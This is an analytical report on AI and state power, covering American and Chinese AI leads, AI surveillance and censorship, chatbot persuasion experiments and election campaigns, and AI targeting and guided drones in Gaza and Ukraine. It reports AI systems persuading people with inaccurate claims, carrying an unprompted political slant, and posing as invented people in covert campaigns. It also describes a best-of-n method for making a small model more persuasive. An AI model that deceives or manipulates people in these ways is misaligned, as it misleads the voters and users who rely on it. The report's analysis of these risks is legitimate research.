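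AI adoption is slow even in the leading country. The share of American firms reporting AI use in a Census Bureau survey rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. The survey counts any use, so it is a poor measure of how much firms depend on AI. But slow adoption means that much of the economic benefit of the American lead is still to come, so countries that adopt AI faster could still gain the advantage that Ding's theory predicts for them.

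### If research feedback strengthens

So far, followers have kept up while people did most of the research. Whether that continues depends on who speeds up. The table gives an illustrative calculation of where a leader and a follower would stand a year after one or both start working twice as fast. It assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that progress before the speed-up was about 13 points a year on Epoch's index, the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

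| Who speeds up | Months since the leader was at the follower's level | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both at once | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| The follower six months after the leader | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Only the leader | 9 | 18 | 19.5 |

The lag in months, which most reports quote, can be misleading. It is the same in the first and third rows, although the gap in capability has doubled. In the last row it rises only from six months to nine, although the follower would need 18 months to catch up. A widening lead would show up earlier in the gap in points. Epoch's figure of 8 points covers the period up to May 2026, before Anthropic finished training the three models that METR found.

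If followers keep copying what leaders do, we should expect the third row, where the leader would have a larger advantage that lasted no longer than today's. The last row would require the leader to keep both its methods and its models secret, and the follower to be unable to build good research AI of its own. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies are becoming more secretive. However, leaders may choose to slow down. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, which would give followers time to catch up unless they joined it.

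Chips may also become more important. While people do the research, a small team with a good idea can make up for a lack of computing power, as Moonshot did. Once AI does the research, as in the growth models, the supply of chips limits how many AI researchers can run, and the United States has several times as many chips as China. The short leads of 2024 to 2026 are therefore weak evidence about leads after that change.

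## What deployed surveillance systems have done for governments

The intensification view is that governments will use AI they can already buy to watch and control people more closely, whichever country leads in AI. Governments have been buying such systems for more than a decade, so researchers can check part of this prediction against records of contracts, protests and arrests.

### What AI adds to surveillance

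Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and nearly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million people.

Facial-recognition software identifies people in video by turning each face into a list of numbers and comparing it with lists made from photos on file. Other software links records of a person's travel, phone calls and payments so an officer can see them together. Language models can also analyse text and transcribed speech, and may recognise a joke about a banned protest even when it doesn't use the name a keyword filter would catch.

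By a rough calculation, a government that wanted to read one million messages a day would spend about $28 a day with a small AI model, $1,500 with a stronger one, or $28,000 with human readers. This assumes that each message, with its share of the instructions to the model, takes up 200 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge), and that the model writes 20 tokens in reply. The small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, Google's 2025 list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The stronger one costs $5 and $25, Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.5. The human readers are assumed to take 20 seconds per message, work eight hours a day and earn $40 a day.

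Models also make mistakes. Suppose both models find 90 of the 100 messages that interest the police, but the small model wrongly flags 1 percent of all other messages and the stronger one 0.1 percent. An officer spends five minutes checking each flagged message.

| Who reads the messages | Daily cost of reading | Officers needed to check flags | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 694 people | $27,800 | none | $27,800 |
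| Small model | $28 | 105 | $4,200 |
| Stronger model | $1,500 | 11 | $2,000 |

The small model reads the messages for about a thousandth of what people would cost, but the total cost falls only about sevenfold because people have to check its false alarms. The stronger model costs more to run but less overall. These error rates are guesses, and the prices are probably too high by now, since models of a given quality keep getting cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of getting the messages, which can be very difficult when they are encrypted.

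Checking the model's flags is a bigger obstacle at a national scale. Tencent reported that WeChat users sent 45 billion messages a day in 2018. The small model could process them all for about $1.3 million a day, but checking the messages it flagged would take 4.7 million officers. A government would have to watch fewer people, buy a better model or punish people without checking, which would cost the least but require a willingness to punish innocent people.

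### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best causal evidence is about facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI, which they found by searching almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

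It is harder to show that the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy AI where people protest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but can't be controlled by the police. An algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest from 18 weather measures and data on whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

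One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and more AI combined with more cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce it either, which is evidence against the idea that well-run places both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

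The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, as the published standard error implies a 95 percent range from roughly zero to a half. The unrest data come from news reports, so the results could partly reflect protests that went unreported. Beraja and colleagues doubt that censorship explains the pattern, because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees. They also don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

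Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks. This is a small step towards replacing the people a ruler depends on, although many officers remain.

The purchases also helped the companies that sold the software. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call the possible result "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens an autocratic government and the government's purchases improve the AI. This happened in facial recognition, where police could supply valuable data such as street video, so it is weak evidence that repression would help China take the lead in general-purpose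 AI.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals to export surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports of surveillance AI showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies did not.

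Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 deals each for surveillance systems from all sellers, compared with 8.5 for the other countries. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections when mature democracies imported Chinese systems. In autocracies and weak democracies, imports during unrest coincided with a decline in political institutions. That doesn't show that the systems caused the decline, since a ruler who is cracking down may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

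The data come mainly from company announcements, and American firms may not disclose sales to dictators. But comparisons between China and other exporters gave similar results when the American deals were excluded. Whatever the true totals are, a government doesn't need to lead in AI to use it against its own people, because it can buy the technology from a country that does.

### Language models as censors and police clerks

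Evidence on language models is newer and consists mostly of documented cases. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked.

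A model can also censor by refusing to answer. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several chatbots 145 questions about Chinese politics and found that Chinese models refused far more often than American ones. In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), ASPI's Fergus Ryan describes a state that uses AI to shape what people believe is true. Users are less likely to notice censorship in a fluent but incomplete answer than on a blocked page.

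AI companies sometimes catch officials using their products to plan surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who asked ChatGPT to help design monitoring tools. One wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose targets included dissidents inside and outside China. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* reports that operators posed as American immigration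 officials to frighten a dissident living in the United States.

The operation seems to have involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, so AI had not replaced most of the staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups typically combine AI with older tools and sometimes use several models. This fits intensification well. However, OpenAI sees only what people do on its own services. It would not see a police force running an open-weight model on its own computers, and the most automated systems may be the hardest to observe.

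### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies use much of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites material on British live facial recognition and the American number-plate camera company Flock, alongside sources on China. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. The police used a watchlist of suspects and offenders, but the same cameras could find protesters just as accurately if the police put them on the watchlist.

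How governments use surveillance systems depends more on the law than on the software. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use an exception.

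American law leaves larger gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company, but agencies have since bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. AI makes such purchases more useful because it can link millions of records that reveal little on their own. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense was partly about whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

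Legal protection also depends on who is in office. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that federal law enforcement extensively monitored online activists who opposed immigration raids in Minnesota, and that the government prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests. These cases show political surveillance in a democracy, but not how much of the work AI did.

### What the democracy indices measure

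Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, publishes *Freedom on the Net* every year. The report scores countries out of 100 on 21 indicators covering internet access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. *Freedom on the Net 2025* found that conditions had worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. People in at least 57 countries had faced arrest or imprisonment for what they said online, a record. The 2026 edition found a decline in 16 of 38 countries and an improvement in eight. It left out 34 of the countries in the earlier edition, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

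The V-Dem Institute in Sweden measures democracy more broadly, using assessments by more than 4,200 experts. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Governments in 32 of the 44 increased media censorship, and 30 repressed civil society. The report no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy.

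Both indices show more repression, but neither isolates the effect of AI. V-Dem's country average for democracy peaked in 2012, before most governments had modern facial recognition and a decade before ChatGPT, so AI may have worsened the decline but can't have started it.

Freedom House concludes from 15 years of scores that digital repression has been essential to the security of authoritarian governments. It points to Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela, whose scores fell the most and which tightened control when their rulers faced challenges. But a country's score usually improves after a repressive ruler falls, so a list of the largest declines tends to leave out rulers whom digital repression failed to save. In Bangladesh, for example, a student-led uprising removed Sheikh Hasina in August 2024 despite her government's extensive censorship and surveillance.

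Iran's government survived mass protests in January 2026 mainly by older methods. Vesteinsson reports that it killed thousands of people, imprisoned about 50,000 and shut down most of the internet for 20 days. A shutdown cuts off many of the messages that surveillance software could read. A government that trusted its software to find the organisers would have less reason to shut down the internet.

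### Whether automation misinforms the ruler

In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make autocrats less well informed. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and officials who fear blame report good news. An AI trained on such data may conclude that a harmful policy is popular. If the ruler then extends the policy and punishes its critics, the next round of data will be even more misleading. Democracies have their own problems with AI, but elections and a free press make it easier to find such mistakes.

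Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. He found that AI censored less accurately when its training data came from a more heavily censored environment. Accuracy fell more during crises, when people said things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more data from the censored environment did not easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped.

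A ruler can reply that staying in power doesn't require knowing what people think. Facial recognition can identify someone at a protest even if they have never criticised the government online. Location records and private messages are harder to falsify than public posts, at least until people start leaving their phones at home. Without AI, a ruler often has to rely on officials who have reasons to lie. A central government that reads citizens' complaints directly might learn what local officials would rather conceal.

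Years of monitoring did not prevent protests against Covid restrictions in several large Chinese cities in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance had done little to prevent a damaging policy mistake, but police used phone data and facial recognition to track down people who had taken part in the protests. Farrell, Newman and Wallace therefore give a better reason to expect autocrats with AI to make bad decisions than to expect them to lose power.

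### Cheaper repression or longer-lived regimes

The best-supported claim is that AI makes repression cheaper. Police in China hired fewer officers after buying AI, and language models have made reading messages almost free. But AI has lowered the cost of finding people, not of acting against them. Governments still need police to arrest them, and soldiers who will obey orders if a crowd fills the streets.

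There is good evidence that AI reduces protest, but it comes only from China and concerns an older technology. People who expect the police to identify them may stay at home, which can reduce visible repression as well as protest. Counts of arrests would then miss part of the effect.

Nobody has shown that AI surveillance makes regimes last longer, and the effect would be hard to detect even if it were large. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies. If 5 percent of them fall in a typical year and AI surveillance reduces that risk by a quarter, the average would drop from 4.6 falls a year to about 3.5. A researcher would need almost 50 years of data from before the adoption of AI surveillance, and as many from after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. Comparing countries with and without AI surveillance would not easily solve the problem, because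 rulers often buy these systems when they are already in trouble.

Most surveillance research also focuses on the threat of popular uprisings, but Svolik found that dictators lose power to insiders far more often. Cameras in public squares do little against a general who is planning a coup. A language model that monitors every senior officer's messages could do much more to keep a ruler in power, but no public study has measured how often governments use AI this way or whether it works.

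## What experiments and campaigns show about AI persuasion

Surveillance helps a government deal with people who already oppose it. If AI could also change their minds, a leader would need fewer police. Some takeover scenarios depend on this, such as Forethought's story of a head of state who uses AI to win elections by landslides. Experiments show that AI can shift people's opinions in a short conversation, but there is little sign in recent elections that this gives political control to whoever controls the AI.

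### How much one conversation changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved these ratings by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

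Opinions about candidates are harder to change, at least in the United States. A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American part had 2,306 participants, whose median conversation lasted about six minutes. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, chatbots discussing policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, where about one in ten participants changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. A third of the American effect remained after a month.

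*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 participants held text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

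| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much more AI achieved, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap slightly.

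The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI no longer had a detectable effect on donations. Still, 1.9 points is a large effect to remain months after one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or only renew it each time it fades.

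*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The large British study also found little benefit from tailoring, since giving models personal information about participants added only 0.4 points. But it did find that interaction made messages more persuasive, and its size makes it the better evidence.

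### Why AI persuades, and what happens to accuracy

AI's advantage over people comes mainly from how much information it can supply. In the 2026 experiments it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

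The 2025 experiments support this. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted views by less than 8.3 points.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of their claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

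The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. However, listeners are poor at detecting them. In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

A country or company with the best AI would not be the only one with this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. The researchers also made a small open-weight model more persuasive by having it draft at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Its effect rose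 from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small parties, foreign governments and fraudsters could use this method.

### From conversations to votes

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's messages. CBS News describes two American examples from 2026. One Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts from AI agents, which led to about 35,000 conversations (1.2 percent of the texts). A congressional candidate in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations (1.7 percent).

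The number of voters a campaign gains is roughly the number it contacts, multiplied by the share who have a conversation and the share of those who change their vote. The table applies this to a campaign that texts a million voters, using the higher response rate and the results of the *Nature* study.

| Assumptions | Hold a conversation | Change their vote | Voters gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| American effect, a month before the election | 1.7 percent | 1.3 percent | about 230 |
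| American effect, just before the election | 1.7 percent | 4 percent | 680 |
| Canadian or Polish effect, just before the election | 1.7 percent | 10 percent | 1,700 |
| American effect, but far more people reply | 20 percent | 4 percent | 8,000 |

If all 680 voters in the second row switched from the opponent, the margin would change by 1,360 votes, or 0.14 percentage points. That could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, so a shift that size would have reversed the result. But few elections are that close, and no campaign could plan to hold power this way.

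The estimates are probably too high. People who reply may already support the candidate, many of their conversations will be shorter than those in the study, and people may not vote the way they say they will. However, the Democratic firm says 10 to 20 percent of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

Opponents can also use AI. The *Nature* results imply that if both American campaigns had reached equal numbers of each other's supporters, more than half of the larger effect would have cancelled out. A side with better arguments, more money or more willing listeners would still have some advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than skill. Since AI lets everyone produce more messages, it could make attention even harder to win.

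### Advertising and covert operations

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first with heavy spending on AI-made ads. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on them rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan who went on to win, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

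Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation still doesn't disrupt elections, partly because voters are "quite discerning". The election result is weak evidence for this, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the advertisements. Many of the videos were also too absurd to believe, and none could answer a viewer's objections. The persuasion experiments suggest that people are much less discerning when false claims come in a polite, well-argued conversation.

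Covert operations have produced a lot of material but reached small audiences. CNA cites a report that Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X to target the American, Israeli and French elections at once. Over 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts, so these totals are a poor measure of how many people read the posts. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles.

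OpenAI found that a Russian network called Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of posts and comments for accounts on X and Telegram. In the operations OpenAI studied, some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI. But these operations had all been detected, and a more successful one might be harder to find.

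### Crowds of invented people

AI could also make a view look popular by inventing people who hold it. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep consistent identities for months, join online communities and adjust their messages to the responses they get. They would create a false impression that most people agree, rather than win an argument. This is a warning about what such agents could do, but it doesn't measure their effect.

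The closest thing to a field test was an unauthorised experiment on Reddit. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI posed as various people, including a trauma counsellor. The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the AI's comments changed people's minds several times as often as human users' comments did, but they decided not to publish it after the forum's moderators objected. Users of that forum want to hear opposing arguments, so the result may not apply to people who don't.

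Known operations are less sophisticated. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin used to create fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. A group like this can now run more accounts with fewer people, but it still has to get past the platforms' checks and find an audience.

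### Slant in the assistants people already use

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience. Google said in 2025 that more than two billion people a month saw the AI summaries in its search results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to AI, the companies supplying it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

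Few people ask chatbots how to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions people ask chatbots are factual, such as when the election takes place. A slanted chatbot would therefore have to influence voters largely through its answers on subjects like crime or taxes, which people may not think of as election information.

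Some evidence suggests that models can persuade people without being told to. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with three language models. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, although nobody had told the models to support him. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge political answers from 24 models, and the participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Perceived slant is only an indirect measure of bias, but if most models do lean the same way, competition between companies would not cancel out the bias.

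Companies can also add a slant deliberately. Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, say Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, has explicitly sought to reflect its owner's views. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The change was crude, so users noticed it almost immediately.

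A subtler slant might last longer. Suppose half of a million voters rely on the same assistant, and its answers change one in 100 of their votes. The favoured candidate gains 5,000 voters, more than seven times the 680 from the texting campaign, and the opponent has no equivalent assistant to respond with. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, because no experiment has followed people who use a slightly biased assistant for months or years.

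Outsiders can detect a consistent slant by asking an assistant thousands of questions, but they have a harder time telling whether an answer leaves out something important or whether the assistant treats some users differently. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) notes that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT for political bias, and Anthropic is working with outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations, but such checks depend on the companies' cooperation.

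Unintentional errors could also matter. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven chatbots and found that 5.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong registration deadline. Two of the chatbots made most of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes one of the two, said the test may have bypassed some of its safeguards. Someone who controlled an assistant could deliberately introduce such errors only in certain districts, where they might pass for ordinary mistakes.

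### Who could turn persuasion into power

To gain lasting control this way, a company would have to serve most voters, hide the slant from rivals and auditors, and keep it up through several elections. It would also need a politician who stayed loyal after winning. Several companies now offer assistants of similar quality, so users who notice a slant can switch. A merger or a large lead in AI would weaken that protection.

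A government that controls its country's AI companies is in a stronger position. It can block foreign assistants and require domestic ones to give the official view, much as Chinese models already refuse many political questions. Opponents then have no assistant of their own, and the government can repeat its message for as long as it stays in power. But such a government already controls the companies and much of the media, so persuasion would mainly help it entrench power it already had.

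## What AI weapons have changed in current wars

Armies now use AI to find targets, steer drones and help plan operations. In Ukraine, AI has made some attacks cheaper and more accurate, but both sides have adapted, and neither had won by the autumn of 2026. Most of the figures on AI's effects come from governments at war or from companies that sell the weapons.

### Finding targets

The best-known case of AI target selection is in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An early check reportedly found that about 10 percent of its choices were wrong. At that rate, up to about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

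Officers still had to approve each target, but some said they took about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders have not been able to examine it.

Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts used to find about 50 a year in Gaza. The military said it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. That is roughly four times the daily rate in the 2014 war, although the increase also reflects a decision to bomb far more heavily. But Hamas was still fighting when a ceasefire began two years into the war.

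Ukraine uses AI to sort intelligence. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes Griselda, a tool that extracts information from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS claims that AI replaces 99 percent of the human labour in this kind of text and audio analysis. Analysts and commanders still have to decide what to do with the results.

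### Help with planning

Planning support is harder to assess because armed forces rarely publish their plans. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and suggests targets, needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This was in exercises, where nobody was jamming the corps's communications or attacking its headquarters.

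American forces have also used Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that they used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that they used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran that began in late February. Commanders still chose the plan and gave the orders. These reports are evidence that staff use AI, but not that it improves their plans.

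### Drones that steer themselves to the target

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. With AI guidance, the pilot typically selects a target, and software steers the drone towards it even without a signal. CSIS found that the software could lock on from about 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

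According to a CSIS study, manually controlled drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, while drones with autonomous navigation hit them 70 to 80 percent of the time. An attack therefore takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous versions in half an hour to a day. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reasons to praise the technology. A hit can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

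Guided drones also cost more. Someone quoted by National Security Journal would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI. The table shows how many hits an army could get for the price of 100 standard drones, which would produce 15 hits at a 15 percent success rate. The prices and the 30 percent success rate in the table are illustrative.

| Price of a guided drone | Hits if 75 percent succeed | Hits if 30 percent succeed |
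|---|---|---|
| Same as a standard drone | 75 | 30 |
| Twice as much | 38 | 15 |
| Three times as much | 25 | 10 |
| Five times as much | 15 | 6 |

A guided drone that costs three times as much as a standard one is worth buying if it succeeds more than 45 percent of the time. The person who preferred three standard drones was right if the guidance software worked badly, as much of it did in 2024 and early 2025.

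In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold during the year (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). The ministry also ran trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

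CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, so an army like this still depends on operators who could refuse an order.

The operator's role may be shrinking. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes drones that an operator guides to an area, and that search for and identify a target on their own if they lose contact. In that case, the operator has approved an area and a type of target, but not the particular vehicle or person the drone hits. The expert still expects operators to be necessary for years, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could endanger civilians or friendly troops by mistake.

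### What the casualty figures show

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* cites a New York Times investigation that attributed 70 percent of deaths and injuries to them. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put drones' share of strikes at over 95 percent. That figure measures strikes rather than casualties, and it comes from a politician who was calling for an "Army of Robots".

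Ukraine's defence ministry claims that drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers in the first ten months of 2026. According to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026*, Ukrainian forces record every strike on video and a government agency checks the results. These records are better evidence than an unsupported claim, but a video may not show whether a soldier was injured. Units also have a reason to overcount, because confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment.

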